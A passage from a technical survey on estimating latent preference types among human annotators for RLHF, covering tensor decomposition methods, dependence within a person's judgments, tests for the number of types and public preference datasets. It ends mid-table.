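Let F be the matrix with a row for each type, containing a 1 and the type's probabilities on questions 2 and 3. Let G be the same for questions 4 and 5. Q again holds the types' shares, and D holds their probabilities on question 1. With F and G in place of M_1 and M_2, Jennrich's argument gives T = FᵀQG and T₊T⁻¹ = FᵀD(Fᵀ)⁻¹.

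Computed from the observed frequencies, T₊T⁻¹ is

| | | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| −0.405 | 1.025 | 0.375 |
| −0.255 | 0.375 | 0.725 |

The matrix's eigenvalues solve λ³ − 1.5λ² + 0.66λ − 0.08 = 0 and are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the types' probabilities on question 1. The eigenvectors, scaled so that the first entry is 1, are (1, 0.8, 0.6), (1, 0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0.4, 0.2). The other two entries in each are that type's probabilities on questions 2 and 3. As a check, multiplying the first row of the matrix by the first eigenvector gives −0.25 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 0.8, the first eigenvalue.

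The shares follow from the first column of T. It equals the sum of the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its type's share:

(1, 0.54, 0.58) = 0.5 · (1, 0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 · (1, 0.2, 0.8) + 0.2 · (1, 0.4, 0.2).

No other shares satisfy this, because the eigenvectors are linearly independent. The matrix (Fᵀ)⁻¹T equals QG, and dividing each row of QG by the corresponding type's share gives that type's probabilities on questions 4 and 5.

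Recovering three types required five questions when everyone answered all of them. Here each person answers only three of the five, but precise estimates then require many people. The standard error of type 3's estimated probability on question 1 is about 8.1/√N, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 26,000 people. Oh and Shah's tensor method can also work with three judgments per person because it gives people different questions from a pool.

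Random assignment is convenient but not essential. In a 2006 working version of the paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu let the next covariate depend on the current covariate and choice. Dividing each sequence's frequency by the probabilities of its covariate changes again gives a mixture of products. An interface that chooses follow-up questions based on someone's last answer would fit this model if it used the same rule for all types and could always ask any question next. A chatbot whose users write their own prompts may not fit it, because people who like detail may ask different things from people who like brevity.

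The approach also needs many people in each cell of the table. If nearly every comparison involves a new prompt and two new responses, almost every cell is empty. The analyst can group comparisons into a few kinds, such as short against long or formal against casual. A type's probability then becomes an average over all comparisons of one kind. The argument still holds if each person's comparisons are independent random draws from their kinds. It can fail if a person's comparisons come from the same conversation, because they share features that the grouping ignores.

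### Choices that depend on the previous one

In panel data a choice often affects the next one, as when a household buys the brand it bought last week. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that the types can still be identified from six periods if a choice depends only on the type, the current covariates and the previous period, in the same way every period.

Six periods supply the three measurements. Among people of the same type with the same choices and covariates in periods 1, 3 and 5, what happens in period 2 can affect period 4 only through period 3, which is the same for all of them. Periods 2, 4 and 6 are therefore independent given the type. Without varied questions, three yes/no answers would again separate only two types.

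This model could fit an annotator who compares each pair with the pair just before it, but it would not fit one who slowly tires or who remembers an answer from ten questions ago.

Kasahara and Shimotsu also estimated choice probabilities with a flexible logit model that adds terms as the sample grows. In their simulations, it was almost as accurate as maximum likelihood with the parametric model.

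### Estimating each type's distribution

The worked example used a single event on question 1, that the respondent chose the first option. If the first answer is a rating, every interval of the scale gives its own T₊, and all the matrices T₊T⁻¹ have the same eigenvectors. If two types use an interval almost equally often, their eigenvectors are hard to separate from that interval's matrix alone. Joint diagonalization looks for the one set of eigenvectors that comes closest to diagonalizing all the matrices at once.

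*Nonparametric estimation of finite measures* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Robin, 2014) takes this approach. Its estimators need only three measurements per person, so they suit short panels. The paper applies them to workers' annual earnings. The later version, *Nonparametric estimation of finite mixtures from repeated measurements*, reports simulations in which the confidence intervals had good coverage even in small samples.

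Annual earnings are the same quantity measured every year, whereas annotators seldom face the same question twice. *Nonparametric Estimation of Non-Exchangeable Latent-Variable Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Robin, 2017) is closer to the preference setting because it lets each measurement have its own distribution. The method first estimates weights that turn averages over the whole population into averages for one type, then uses them to estimate whatever the analyst wants to know about that type.

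In the five-question example, each person's weight starts at −0.875 and increases by 3.75 if they chose the first option on question 2 and by 1.25 if they chose it on question 3. The weights average 1 among people of type 1 and 0 among people of types 2 and 3. Multiplying each person's response time on question 4 by their weight, averaging the products and dividing by type 1's share, 0.5, gives an estimate of type 1's average response time. This doesn't require assigning anyone to a type or assuming a shape for the distribution of response times, but within each type, response times must be independent of the answers to questions 2 and 3.

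Some of the weights are negative, so in a small sample the estimated distribution can be negative in places. The usual error rates still apply, so if the errors in the weights shrink as 1/√N, the error in a type's mean response time does too. A smooth density is harder to estimate, and the error of a standard kernel estimate shrinks only as N^(−2/5). Counts, such as how many times a person edits a response before accepting it, can avoid this slower rate. *Parametric convergence rate of a non-parametric estimator in multivariate mixtures* (2025) establishes, under some conditions, a rate of 1/√N for the joint distribution of several counts per person when they come from a mixture of Poisson distributions or others in the same family. The types behind this distribution can still be much harder to estimate than the distribution itself.

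## When one person's judgments are not independent

Almost every method described so far assumes that a person's answers are independent once the analyst knows their type. If they are not, the covariance between two answers is the covariance of the types' mean answers plus an extra term,

Σ_a q_a Cov(x_k, x_l | type a).

The data reveal only the total, so an analyst can mistake dependence within types for a difference between them.

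### Copying an earlier answer

Suppose a population has no types. Everyone answers a question twice and has the same mean answer, μ. The second answer copies the first with probability ρ and is a fresh answer otherwise. The average product of the two answers is ρ + (1 − ρ)μ², so their covariance is ρ(1 − μ²). When answers split evenly (μ = 0), the covariance is ρ. An analyst who uses this covariance to measure persistent disagreement would estimate ρ, although the true value is zero.

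With ρ = 0.36, the two repeats give exactly the same results as in population VI, which has two equally common types and no copying.

Asking the question a third time can expose the copying. If the second and third answers each copy the first with probability 0.36, each has a covariance of 0.36 with the first but only 0.36², or 0.13, with each other. Genuine types would make all three covariances equal. But if the analyst treated the answers as responses to three different questions, a model with two types would fit perfectly, with each person's type determined by their first answer. One type would always choose the first option on question 1, and the other would always choose the second.

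Some patterns of copying cannot be detected from the answers alone. Suppose each person chooses their first answer by flipping a fair coin. After n answers, they copy a randomly chosen earlier answer of their own with probability n/(n + 2), and otherwise flip the coin again. This process, known as Pólya's urn, produces the same distribution of answers as a population in which nobody copies and each person has a fixed probability of choosing the first option, with those probabilities spread uniformly from 0 to 1. The analyst cannot tell the two apart however many times each person repeats the judgment, and so needs other evidence, such as whether answers agree less when the repeats are further apart.

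### Where dependence comes from

Memory is the most obvious cause of copying, since people who recognize a comparison may repeat their earlier choice to be consistent. They may also adopt a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed participants the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. Wu cites earlier experiments in which similar swaps affected people's later choices, so a recorded answer may influence the next one even if it was wrong. The low detection rate also suggests that people remember their choices poorly, which should make deliberate copying less common. However, participants saw only one response after each swap and might have remembered more if they had seen both again.

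Fatigue causes dependence if it affects people of the same type differently. If they all tire equally and see the questions in the same order, only the type's answer probabilities on late questions change. But suppose a type's mean answer is 0.8 and half its members start answering at random towards the end, with a mean of 0. Two late answers then have a covariance of 0.16 within the type, because a person who answers one carefully probably answers the other carefully too.

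Preferences can also drift between sessions. Suppose two equally common types have mean answers of 0.6 and −0.6, and a tenth of each type switches to the other before the next session. The covariance between two answers from the same person is then 0.36 within a session but 0.29 between sessions. Annotators may also change as they learn the task, so *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after the main task.

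If a person reacts unusually to a prompt, that reaction affects all their judgments about responses to it. For example, a reader of the brevity type who finds an article confusing may prefer the longer summary in every comparison about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs for comparison. The paper describes these comparisons as "very correlated within each labeling task".

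When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, but the training objective still added a separate term for each pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present the same kind of sum as the standard objective. This sum does not model the dependence between one person's answers, and an analyst would need to model it before using those answers to find types.

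Finally, people of the same type can differ in how strong their preferences are. If half of a type has a mean answer of 0.8 on every question and the other half has 0.4, every covariance within the type is 0.04. This disagreement is real and persistent, so τ is still correct. But a model that wrongly assumes the type's members all share the same answer probabilities may need extra types to fit the data.

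### Pairs read off one ranking

The comparisons within one person's ranking are dependent even when everyone has the same preferences. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the Plackett–Luce model of rankings in terms of random times. Each item receives an independent, exponentially distributed time with a mean inversely proportional to its weight, and the items are ranked from shortest time to longest. An item's time therefore affects every comparison that includes it.

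In a ranking of three equally weighted items a, b and c, each finishes first with probability 1/3. Item a beats both b and c exactly when it finishes first, so its two wins occur together with probability 1/3. Each win has probability 1/2 on its own, so they would occur together with probability 1/4 if they were independent. If each comparison is coded as +1 when a wins and −1 when it loses, the covariance between the two is 1/3.

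Oh and Shah treat distinct pairs from one ranking as effectively independent. They justify this in a footnote by the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the odds between two items don't depend on which other items are available. This property guarantees that i finishes ahead of j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), whatever else is in the ranking. But it concerns one pair at a time and does not make the results for different pairs independent.

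*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) uses the property more narrowly, to bound the error in the estimated win probability of one fixed pair over a series of choices. The results for pairs with no item in common, such as a against b and c against d, are independent because they depend on separate sets of independent times.

Treating pairs that share an item as independent can produce types that don't exist. Suppose everyone ranks four items uniformly at random, and the analyst uses the comparisons of a with b, c and d. All three covariances are 1/3 and the third moment is zero. The formulas for two types then give two equally common types, with mean answers of 0.58 and −0.58 on all three questions. The analyst would report that half the population likes a and half dislikes it, although nobody has any preference.

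In Oh and Shah's setting, the problem shrinks as the number of items grows. If the pool contains every pair of n items, two different pairs chosen at random share an item with probability 4/(n + 1), which is 36 percent for 10 items and 4 percent for 100. An analyst could discard the affected moments and fill them in, as the algorithm already does with the diagonal of M2, but the existing proofs cover only a missing diagonal. The problem does not arise if people consider each pair separately and afresh.

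Dependence between pairs can even bias the weights of a single type. Khetan and Oh explain that when people give partial rankings, treating every available pair as an independent, equally important comparison can leave an error that doesn't disappear with more data. They instead select the pairs more carefully and weight them by the structure of each ranking. This corrects the type's weights but leaves the pairs dependent, so it would not correct the moments used to find types.

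### How stable people's answers are

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent retest of pairwise choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features randomized to make the comparisons harder to remember. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The rate was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs.

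These rates understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers 32 percent of the time when asked the same question twice. Chatbot comparisons may be no more stable, since answers on retest agreed only 68 percent of the time in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Slight preferences proved inconsistent, so the researchers tested their reward model only on comparisons where people had expressed a strong preference.

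Inconsistent answers do not by themselves violate conditional independence, which allows any amount of independent noise within a person. But it would be violated if a person's answers tended to agree less as the time between them grew. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session and found that two sessions' models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' features over time. This could reflect fatigue or clearer preferences, and Keswani and colleagues note that choices alone do not show which.

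Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotations reflect no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question on different occasions were often only weakly related. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses rated on a 100-point scale, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's rating of identical content changed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers without any underlying preference, and 14 as preferences the annotator constructed on the spot.

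These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. The classification also depends partly on interpreting whether the content gave people a plausible basis for a preference. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. Inattention is a simpler explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently.

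A person with no preference who flips a fair coin for each answer satisfies conditional independence and belongs to a type with mean answers of zero. Constructed preferences make types harder to find. If a person's answers depend on whatever consideration is on their mind, that consideration can affect several answers in the same session and make them dependent.

### What the data can test

With two types and three different yes/no questions, seven frequencies determine seven unknowns, so nothing is left over to test the model. A fourth question gives 15 frequencies against nine unknowns, which leaves six equations to check. Two of them involve only covariances. Since C_kl = q_1 q_2 d_k d_l for two types,

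C12·C34 = C13·C24 = C14·C23.

If these products clearly differ, the two-type model is wrong, either because some answers are dependent within types or because there are more types. If they are equal, the model may still be wrong. For example, answers generated by Pólya's urn have equal covariances, so they satisfy both equations, but their fourth moment doesn't fit two types. The average product of four answers is 0.20, whereas two types with the same means, covariances and third moments would give 0.11.

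After fitting a latent class model (a model of unobserved types), researchers often check each pair of questions by comparing the observed 2 × 2 table with the one the model predicts. The bivariate residual is a chi-squared statistic that measures the mismatch, and a large value suggests dependence that the types don't explain. *Profiling of victimization, perpetration, and participation*, a study of people with severe mental illness, treats values above 4 as violations. In *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test*, a two-type model of four tests left a residual of 10.03 between visual inspection and colposcopy or biopsy. The researchers added a dependence term for that pair, which greatly improved the fit.

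*Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2020) points out that fixed cutoffs are unreliable because the residual's exact distribution is unknown. One solution is the bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and checks how often a residual as large as the observed one appears.

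But a large residual can point to the wrong pair. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests in which tests 1 and 2 were dependent among people with the disease. The simulations covered 504 combinations of settings, with 500 to 5,000 people per dataset. A check based on the difference between observed and predicted correlations flagged tests 1 and 2 in only 12.1 percent of cases, but tests 3 and 4 in 64.9 percent. The chi-squared check for each pair also flagged the wrong tests far more often than the right ones. Checks of the model's overall fit missed the dependence in about a third of datasets.

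The covariance equations suggest why. Take two equally common types with means of 0.6 and −0.6 on four questions, so that every covariance is 0.36. Now let dependence within the types raise C12 to 0.56. Two fits each reproduce five of the six covariances:

| Fitted means, questions 1 and 2 | Fitted means, questions 3 and 4 | Covariance it misses | Size of the miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.60 | ±0.60 | C12 | 0.20 |
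| ±0.75 | ±0.48 | C34 | 0.13 |

The second fit has the smaller error, but it exaggerates how much the types differ on questions 1 and 2 and puts the unexplained dependence between questions 3 and 4. Okkaoglu and colleagues found a similar bias, with the model usually overestimating how well the dependent tests detected the disease. The checks worked better when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. This agrees with the calculation here, because a larger C34 increases the wrong fit's error.

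Another approach estimates the correlations within each type together with the model's other parameters, using a prior that favours values near zero. Lee and colleagues simulated this with two types and ten yes/no questions. False alarms stayed below 5 percent, but detecting a correlation of 0.5 with at least 80 percent power required about 500 people and a suitably wide prior. Even 1,000 people weren't enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 with that power.

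Researchers can test for dependence without relying on a fitted model by randomly assigning some people to see two questions next to each other and others to see the same questions far apart. If the answers depend only on stable types, their covariance should be the same in both groups. A higher covariance for adjacent questions would indicate memory, mood or another short-lived influence. This test doesn't require knowing the number of types, but it cannot detect dependence that lasts throughout the study.

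### Remedies and their limits

If the analyst knows which judgments depend on each other, the simplest remedy is to put them in one block, since Kruskal's theorem allows any dependence inside a block. With two types and four questions, the blocks could be {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. This model is still generically identifiable, and it has 11 unknowns instead of nine, which leaves four equations to test.

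Comparisons about the same prompt can form a block, provided that each person judges responses to at least three prompts. A complete ranking of four responses can count as a single answer with 24 possible values. Larger blocks need more data, because a block of six yes/no judgments has 63 free probabilities for each type, compared with six if the judgments are independent. Blocks cannot remove an influence that affects all of them, such as a person's general carelessness or unusually strong preference for brevity.

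Spacing out repeated questions reduces the influence of memory. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two responses were, placed at least 12 other items between repeats and swapped the sides on which the responses appeared. Swapping sides separates a habit of clicking on the left from a preference for the response shown there, but people can still recognize the responses. Leaving days between sessions should help more, but preferences can change in that time and some participants drop out. In Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

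When an answer influences only the next one, the analyst can model that influence directly, as Kasahara and Shimotsu do with six periods of panel data. A general model of dependence has too many unknowns. With two types and four yes/no questions, each type has six correlations between pairs of answers, 12 in total, but only six equations are left to estimate them. Lee and colleagues warn that adding such correlations often makes a model unidentifiable or its estimates unstable.

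Hidden Markov models are designed for drift. Each person is in a hidden state that can change from one judgment to the next, with fixed probabilities for each change, and each answer depends only on the current state. Given the state in the middle of a sequence, the answers before it, the answer at that point and the answers after it are independent. They can therefore serve as the three blocks for Kruskal's theorem. Allman and colleagues prove that a model with r states and v possible answers is generically identifiable from 2k + 1 consecutive answers if

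C(k + v − 1, v − 1) ≥ r.

The left-hand side is the number of different tallies that k answers can produce. For yes/no questions it equals k + 1, so 2r − 1 consecutive answers are enough, the same number as for r permanent types and one repeated question. Fewer answers are enough when each question has more options. With six states, 11 yes/no answers are enough, or five answers with three options each.

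This theorem assumes that each state has the same answer probabilities throughout the sequence. That suits a repeated question, or questions drawn at random from one pool, better than a fixed list of different questions. If people can eventually move from any state to any other, then in the long run everyone divides their time among the states in the same proportions. In that case there are no permanent preference types, and the estimated shares describe the fraction of people in each state at a given moment.

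## Estimating the number of types

Kruskal's theorem and the algorithms based on it take r, the number of types, as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate r. If the estimate is too low, at least one reported type blends several real ones. If it is too high, the fit splits a real type or turns noise into a new one.

Linked judgments give information about r, the number of types, even when they don't determine the types themselves. In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013) prove that a single two-way table gives a lower bound on r, and that this bound is usually exact if the table is large enough.

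### Counting types with a two-block table

Split each person's judgments into two blocks, and let T be the table of how often each combination of answers in the first block occurs with each combination in the second. Let F and G contain the types' probabilities for the two blocks, with one row for each type. If the blocks are independent given the type, then

T = FᵀQG,

where Q is again the diagonal matrix of shares. The rank of T is therefore at most r, and it equals r if the rows of F are linearly independent and the rows of G are too.

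Suppose three types answer four yes/no questions, with these probabilities of choosing the first option:

| Type | Share | Questions 1 and 3 | Questions 2 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With questions 1 and 2 in one block and 3 and 4 in the other, T is

| Questions 1, 2 | 3, 4: first, first | 3, 4: first, second | 3, 4: second, first | 3, 4: second, second |
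| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first, first | 0.2128 | 0.0544 | 0.0832 | 0.0256 |
| first, second | 0.0544 | 0.0184 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| second, first | 0.0832 | 0.0256 | 0.1408 | 0.0544 |
| second, second | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0544 | 0.0904 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.64² + 0.3 × 0.16² + 0.2 × 0.04². The rank is below four because, in every row, the third entry plus 16 times the second equals four times the sum of the first and last. The first, third and fourth columns are linearly independent, so the rank is three.

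Four yes/no questions are generically enough to show that there are at least three types, although Goodman found that they generically do not identify the three. With b yes/no judgments in each block, the table has 2^b rows and can show at most 2^b types. Showing r types therefore takes 2⌈log2 r⌉ different questions, one fewer than Allman and colleagues' theorem requires to identify them. If the judgments all repeat one question, the table can show at most b + 1 types.

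As with Kruskal's theorem, only dependence between blocks is a problem. Here it can add false types.

The rank can also be lower than the number of types. A block of two questions can separate moderates from a blend of two opposed camps only if the camps differ on both questions. If the camps differ on just one, and the moderates share their answer probabilities on the other, the moderates' distribution over the block is exactly a blend of the camps' distributions, so the moderates add nothing to the rank. Splitting a longer questionnaire differently may reveal them, and Kasahara and Shimotsu combine tests over several splits.

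Reproducing a table can take more types than its rank. Some tables of rank three, for example, cannot be written as a mixture of three types, because one type would need negative probabilities. The smallest number of types that can reproduce a table is its nonnegative rank, which is NP-hard to compute. The two ranks agree when the ordinary rank is at most two, or when either block has at most three possible answers. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that in larger tables they differ only on a set of parameters of measure zero, provided the table has at least r rows and r columns.

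### Deciding which singular values are zero

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In the example, the singular values are 0.296, 0.112, 0.054 and 0. Sampling noise makes the last one positive in almost any real table. With 500 people, its typical size is about 0.007, while the third has a standard error of 0.012.

Kasahara and Shimotsu test whether the table's rank is zero, then one, then two, and so on, stopping at the first value they cannot reject. Their statistic measures what remains of the table after removing the largest singular values, weighted by the estimated sampling noise. If the tested rank k is correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (s − k)(t − k) degrees of freedom, where s and t are the numbers of rows and columns in the table. At a fixed 5 percent significance level, the procedure finds too many types in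 about 5 percent of large samples. The estimate converges to the true rank if the significance level shrinks towards zero slowly enough as the sample grows.

In *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models*, Kwon and Mbakop (2019) instead compare the singular values with a bound on the total error in the table. For each j, they take the square root of the sum of the squares of the jth and all later singular values. Their estimate of the rank is the number of these square roots that exceed the bound. They prove that the estimate exceeds the true rank with probability at most 2δ at any sample size, where the analyst chooses δ. The estimate also converges to the true rank if δ shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows.

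This protection against overcounting can make the method miss real types. Applied directly to the 4 × 4 table with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.6/√N. With 500 people it is 0.115, so the method would miss the third type. Finding that type would take more than 2,000 people. The rank test would usually find it with 500, because it accounts for noise being smaller in some directions than in others.

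Kwon and Mbakop compared the methods on simulated data with three equally common types and continuous measurements. The types' means were one or two standard deviations apart on each measurement when each person had two measurements, and some of the gaps were smaller when each person had eight. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 samples in which each method found three types. The methods in the last three rows use penalties based on information criteria instead of the sequential test.

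| Method | 2 measurements, 500 people | 2 measurements, 2,000 people | 8 measurements, 500 people | 8 measurements, 2,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwon and Mbakop, δ = 0.05 | 0.4 | 39.4 | 0.8 | 50.7 |
| Kwon and Mbakop, δ = 0.4 | 10.6 | 81.8 | 21.9 | 98.9 |
| Sequential rank test | 8.2 | 41.4 | 4.7 | 21.4 |
| Akaike (AIC) | 21.5 | 60.9 | 11.9 | 39.9 |
| Hannan–Quinn | 3.1 | 22.6 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
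| Bayesian (BIC) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Most of the errors were undercounts. When the types' means were at least three standard deviations apart, every method found the right number of types in at least 80 percent of samples, and AIC did worst because it overcounted. Kwon and Mbakop's method overcounted in less than 3 percent of samples in every design, even with δ = 0.4, although the theorem allows up to 80 percent. They therefore recommend larger values of δ. The rank test had trouble when the types' answers never overlapped, probably because many cells of the table were empty. Preference types whose answers are nearly certain could cause the same problem.

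In a simulation closer to yes/no judgments, Kasahara and Shimotsu split each of four continuous measurements at its median, which gave 4 × 4 tables. With 2,000 or more people, their test did about as well as a maximum-likelihood fit with the Hannan–Quinn penalty, even though that fit used the original measurements and the correct shape of the types' distributions.

On real data, the estimated number of types can depend heavily on the method. For a table of 3,497 British fathers' and sons' occupations, Kwon and Mbakop found four types, or five with δ = 0.4, while Kasahara and Shimotsu's methods gave between five and eight. For two sets of five yes/no questions from a law school admission test, both papers found two types in one set and three in the other, although the rank test found only two in each at the 1 percent level.

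### Rare types

A type's contribution to the table is proportional to its share. If the shares in the example were 60, 38 and 2 percent, the third singular value would fall from 0.054 to 0.007. With 500 people, its standard error would be almost as large, so no method could reliably distinguish the rare type from noise. With 5,000 people, the singular value would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

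Some methods assume that no type is too rare. Lyu and Gu require every type's share to be at least some fixed fraction of 1/r, because rare types could otherwise be statistically indistinguishable. Qing (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data*, makes a similar assumption. A guarantee of finding the correct number of types under such conditions is therefore of little use in judging whether a survey has missed a small minority.

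### Likelihood, prediction and long questionnaires

The usual way to choose r is to fit models with increasing numbers of types and keep the one with the lowest BIC, as *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) describes. BIC adds a penalty of log N for each parameter to −2 times the log-likelihood, while AIC adds 2. With ten yes/no questions, each extra type adds ten answer probabilities and a share, or eleven parameters. For 2,000 people, adding a type lowers BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 42, compared with 11 for AIC. BIC is therefore more likely to miss rare or similar types, and AIC is more likely to add false ones. In Kasahara and Shimotsu's simulation with four measurements, AIC substantially overcounted the types even when the model had the correct shape.

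Both criteria also depend on finding the best fit for each number of types. If EM stops at a poor stationary point with four types, three types may look better for that reason alone. Qing adds that the theory behind the criteria relies on regularity conditions that may not hold for mixtures.

Another option is to fit models with different numbers of types to some people's answers and compare the likelihood each model gives to other people's answers. The test must score each person's complete set of answers together. If it scores each judgment separately, ignoring which ones came from the same person, only the population means matter, so a single type with an unrestricted profile can predict as well as any number of types. Even with complete sets, an unnecessary type barely worsens predictions in a large sample, and a rare type barely improves them. Held-out likelihood can therefore be almost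 flat around the true number of types. It is a reasonable way to choose a model for prediction but gives weaker evidence about how many types exist.

Lyu and Gu use the whole matrix of answers, with a row for each person and a column for each question, instead of the two-block table. With answers coded 0 or 1, they estimate the number of types by counting the singular values above 2.01(√m + √N). They prove that, under their other conditions, this count equals the true number of types with probability approaching one as both m and N grow.

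The rule fails with short questionnaires. If half the answers are 1, the squared singular values add up to mN/2, so none can exceed √(mN/2). With eight or fewer judgments per person, this bound is below the threshold, so the rule finds no types. Suppose two equally common types answer 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on half the questions, and with these probabilities swapped on the other half. The second singular value then exceeds the threshold only with more than 40 judgments per person, however many people take part.

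Qing's test checks whether the residuals from a fitted model contain more structure than noise would produce. It starts with one type and adds more until the residuals pass. Its proof assumes that, at the correct number of types, the method assigns every person to the right type with probability approaching one. Three or five noisy judgments per person are too few for that, so the two-block table is the better starting point for short questionnaires.

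### When preferences vary continuously

All these methods assume that a true number of types exists. Suppose instead that each person has their own probability p of choosing the first option on a repeated question, and that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone answers three times, the results are exactly what two equally common types with p equal to 0.211 and 0.789 would produce. If everyone answers five times, three types fit exactly, with p equal to 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 and shares of 28, 44 and 28 percent. An analyst with five answers per person could therefore report that 44 percent of people are moderates, although the population has no such group.

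The rank method gives a similar result. The next table splits each person's answers into two equal blocks. The last column is the approximate number of people needed for the smallest nonzero singular value to be three standard errors from zero.

| Judgments per person | Rank of the table | Smallest nonzero singular value | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.020 | 930 |
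| 6 | 4 | 0.0025 | 12,000 |

The estimated number of types grows with the amount of data. When the number of judgments per person is fixed, the estimate stops growing at the largest number of types that the table can show, and this limit can look like a stable answer.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that the posterior probability of any particular number of types goes to zero as the sample grows if no finite mixture of the assumed components matches the true distribution exactly but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily well. This happens however small the error in the assumed components is. On two gene-expression datasets, the estimate appeared to settle at each sample size but increased as the researchers added data. If the analyst sets a maximum number of types in advance, the estimate typically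 ends up at that maximum.

The theorem requires different finite mixtures to produce different distributions. This condition fails for a fixed number of yes/no answers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to short surveys. It is more relevant to continuous ratings fitted with, say, normal distributions, because real ratings within a type are unlikely to be exactly normal.

When preferences vary continuously, the analyst chooses r according to how closely the types need to approximate them. For the even spread of p, the average distance from a person's true value to the nearest of r equally common, optimally placed types is 1/(4r), which is 0.125 with two types, 0.083 with three and 0.05 with five. A summary for readers may need only two or three types, while personalization may justify more. The shares then describe how the analyst divided a continuous range rather than groups that exist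 independently of the model.

### Choosing the number in preference learning

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and helps with identification when data are limited. For their language models, they tuned the number of types on validation data from each of the known groups, looking at accuracy and the reward margin. The reward margin measures how much more a trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the original model did.

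Accuracy showed no trend as the number of types changed. The reward margin peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so the researchers used four for both datasets. One dataset contained four groups of people, one from each of four countries, but they had built the other from three personalities. The measure is also biased towards larger numbers of types, because it scores each group using whichever model in the collection suits it best, and a larger collection offers more chances of a good match.

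This kind of tuning requires extensive answers from a varied set of people, and a real survey would not have their group labels. Tuning also cannot replace linked judgments. In the dataset with three personalities, each simulated person made only one choice, so no two-block table was possible. The comparison with a simpler method is also hard to interpret. That method sorted people into two clusters while EM used four types, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the number of groups.

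An analyst who needs only the direction of the population's average preference may not have to choose a number of types, because the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues does not fit types. Otherwise, the analyst can fit models with different numbers of types and check whether the conclusion changes.

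## Which preference datasets record who made each judgment

Moment methods need several judgments linked to the same person, and they work best when many people have answered the same questions. Developers and researchers have handled these two requirements differently in four public datasets.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early and widely used collection of choices between chatbot responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) and expanded it in a version dated February 2026. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes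 safety ratings of chatbot conversations, collected in two parts, DICES-350 and DICES-990. Although these are ratings rather than preferences between two options, the joint distribution of one rater's answers has the same form.

| Dataset | Annotator identifier | People | Judgments per person | People per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
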